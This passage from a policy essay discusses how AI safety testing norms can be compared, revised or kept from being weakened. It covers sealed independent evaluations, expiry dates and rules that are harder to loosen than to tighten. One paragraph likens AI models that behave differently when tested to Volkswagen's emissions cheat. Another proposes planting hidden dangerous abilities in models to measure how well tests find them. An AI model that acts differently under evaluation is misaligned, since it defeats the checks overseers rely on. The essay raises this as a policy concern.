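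### Comparing norms before companies commit

One way to avoid an information cascade is to collect people's judgements before they see anyone else's. An institute could give two candidate tests to five teams and keep their findings sealed until all five had reported. If each team independently has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority will be wrong 16 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for cascades in the earlier example with the same accuracy.

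The support for this measure comes from theory and from experiments on simpler choices, such as Music Lab, where one group chose songs without seeing download counts. Nobody has tried it on safety frameworks. It would also do little good if the five teams had the same training or the same adviser. Genus and Stirling cite Collingridge's example of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Five teams that all trusted Kehoe would have accepted the same mistaken limit.

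The teams should report measurements as well as preferences, because developers choosing on their own may prefer a cheap test to a good one. The most useful measurement would be to train some models to have a hidden dangerous ability and compare how often each test finds it. If one test catches 80 percent of such models and another catches 60 percent, researchers would need about 80 models per test for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Using small modified models makes this affordable, though a test that finds planted abilities may miss ones that arise naturally.

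Who runs the comparison also matters. The wartime keyboard trials lost much of their value because the owner of one keyboard's patent apparently ran them. StrongREJECT also judged its own work, though against human ratings. Even a good comparison can reveal that a norm is inferior without giving anyone an incentive to leave it, as the survival of AdvBench shows.

### Making a change cheaper

A norm is easier to leave when it can be translated into its replacement. Farrell and Simcoe point out that with a converter between standards, nobody has to bear the full burden of switching, and the parties don't have to agree on a single standard first. NIST already publishes tables that match parts of its AI risk framework to ISO standards. For tests, the equivalent would be to run the old and new versions on the same models for a year, so that readers could relate the two sets of scores.

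In the earlier example of two developers with a weak test, a developer that switched alone lost 6 units, so it had to be more than 60 percent sure that its rival was willing to switch. If overlapping scores reduced that loss to 2, it would have to be only more than 33 percent sure. But translation works poorly between norms that measure different things. A table can show that two companies both have a "high" risk level without showing that the levels are equally dangerous, which is one reason Ziosi and colleagues want companies to link thresholds to likelihood and severity. Good translation can also keep an inferior norm in use longer, as address sharing did for the internet's original addressing system.

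Review dates make revision routine, so nobody has to campaign to have a norm reconsidered. Expiry dates are stronger because supporters of the norm must justify keeping it. In the institute's example, choosing now would come out ahead, by 25.2 units to 21.4, if the norm truly expired after three years. But expiry is dangerous if nothing replaces the norm, since society then falls back to 3 units a year. It would be safer to keep the old norm in force until a replacement is ready, or to have a stricter default take over, which would give companies a reason to help write the replacement.

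Fixed dates also work poorly for AI when models change several times a year. Ziosi and colleagues recommend regular reviews along with clear criteria for when a company must update its system. For example, an update could be required when the best models all get nearly the same score on a test, or when a serious incident occurs that the test failed to predict. There is little direct evidence that either regular reviews or such criteria improve safety norms. California's yearly review of its computing threshold will be an early trial.

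Rules that fix a goal and leave the method open avoid locking in any particular test. They work best when somebody can measure whether the goal has been met. For example, a regulator can limit a factory's emissions without choosing its filters. Even then, companies may cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. AI models that behave differently when tested could defeat a safety rule in the same way, without anyone at the company intending it.

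It is harder to measure whether a developer has prevented a rare catastrophe. If the law requires only that a company keep risks acceptable, and the company decides what is acceptable, then the company chooses the goal as well as the method. A better rule might require any test a company uses to find at least nine out of ten planted abilities in a trial that outsiders run. Companies could then compete to build cheaper or more accurate tests, and the law would not need rewriting each time one succeeded.

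Collingridge's advice covers much of this. As Genus and Stirling explain, he favoured decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, that keep several options open, and that lose little if they turn out wrong. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure because their mistakes are expensive to undo. A safety framework need not have any of these features, but a very costly testing centre built around one method might have all three.

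### When flexibility becomes an excuse

People who revise a norm are not always trying to improve it. In the earlier example of the institute's choice over five years, a fixed norm chosen now is worth 42 units on average, while a norm that the institute can revise after a year without penalty is worth 8.4 + 4 × 9.2 = 45.2. But if companies use the reviews to weaken the norm, so that it loses 10 percent of its value each year after the first, the total falls to about 37. Even a loss of 4 percent a year cancels the whole benefit of learning.

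Flexible wording has the same weakness. Farrell and Simcoe note that standards bodies sometimes escape deadlock by agreeing on part of a standard or by including options for different companies. This can be a useful first step, but it can also produce a standard like OSI, where compliant equipment could still fail to communicate. If a safety norm is full of phrases such as "where appropriate", companies can do very different things and all claim to comply.

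Frequent reviews of a safety norm may also favour developers, even if each review is open to everyone, because developers have the resources to attend them all and most of the people the norm protects do not. Collingridge wanted disparate interest groups to share power over decisions and keep adjusting to one another, but Genus and Stirling observe that he never explained how to choose the affected groups or protect the weaker ones.

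One option is to make norms harder to loosen than to tighten. Since 1987 the US Clean Water Act has generally barred regulators from renewing a factory's discharge permit on weaker terms, with exceptions for reasons that include new information. A similar rule for AI could let a company strengthen a safeguard immediately but require published evidence, outside review and a waiting period before it weakened one.

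Such a rule would sometimes preserve a safeguard that does no good, which is close to Karnofsky's complaint about commitments that became sacred cows. It might also discourage companies from making ambitious promises. The rule therefore needs the exception for new information, and someone other than the company has to judge whether the information is good enough. A competitor's decision to weaken its own safeguard should not count as evidence that the safeguard does not work.
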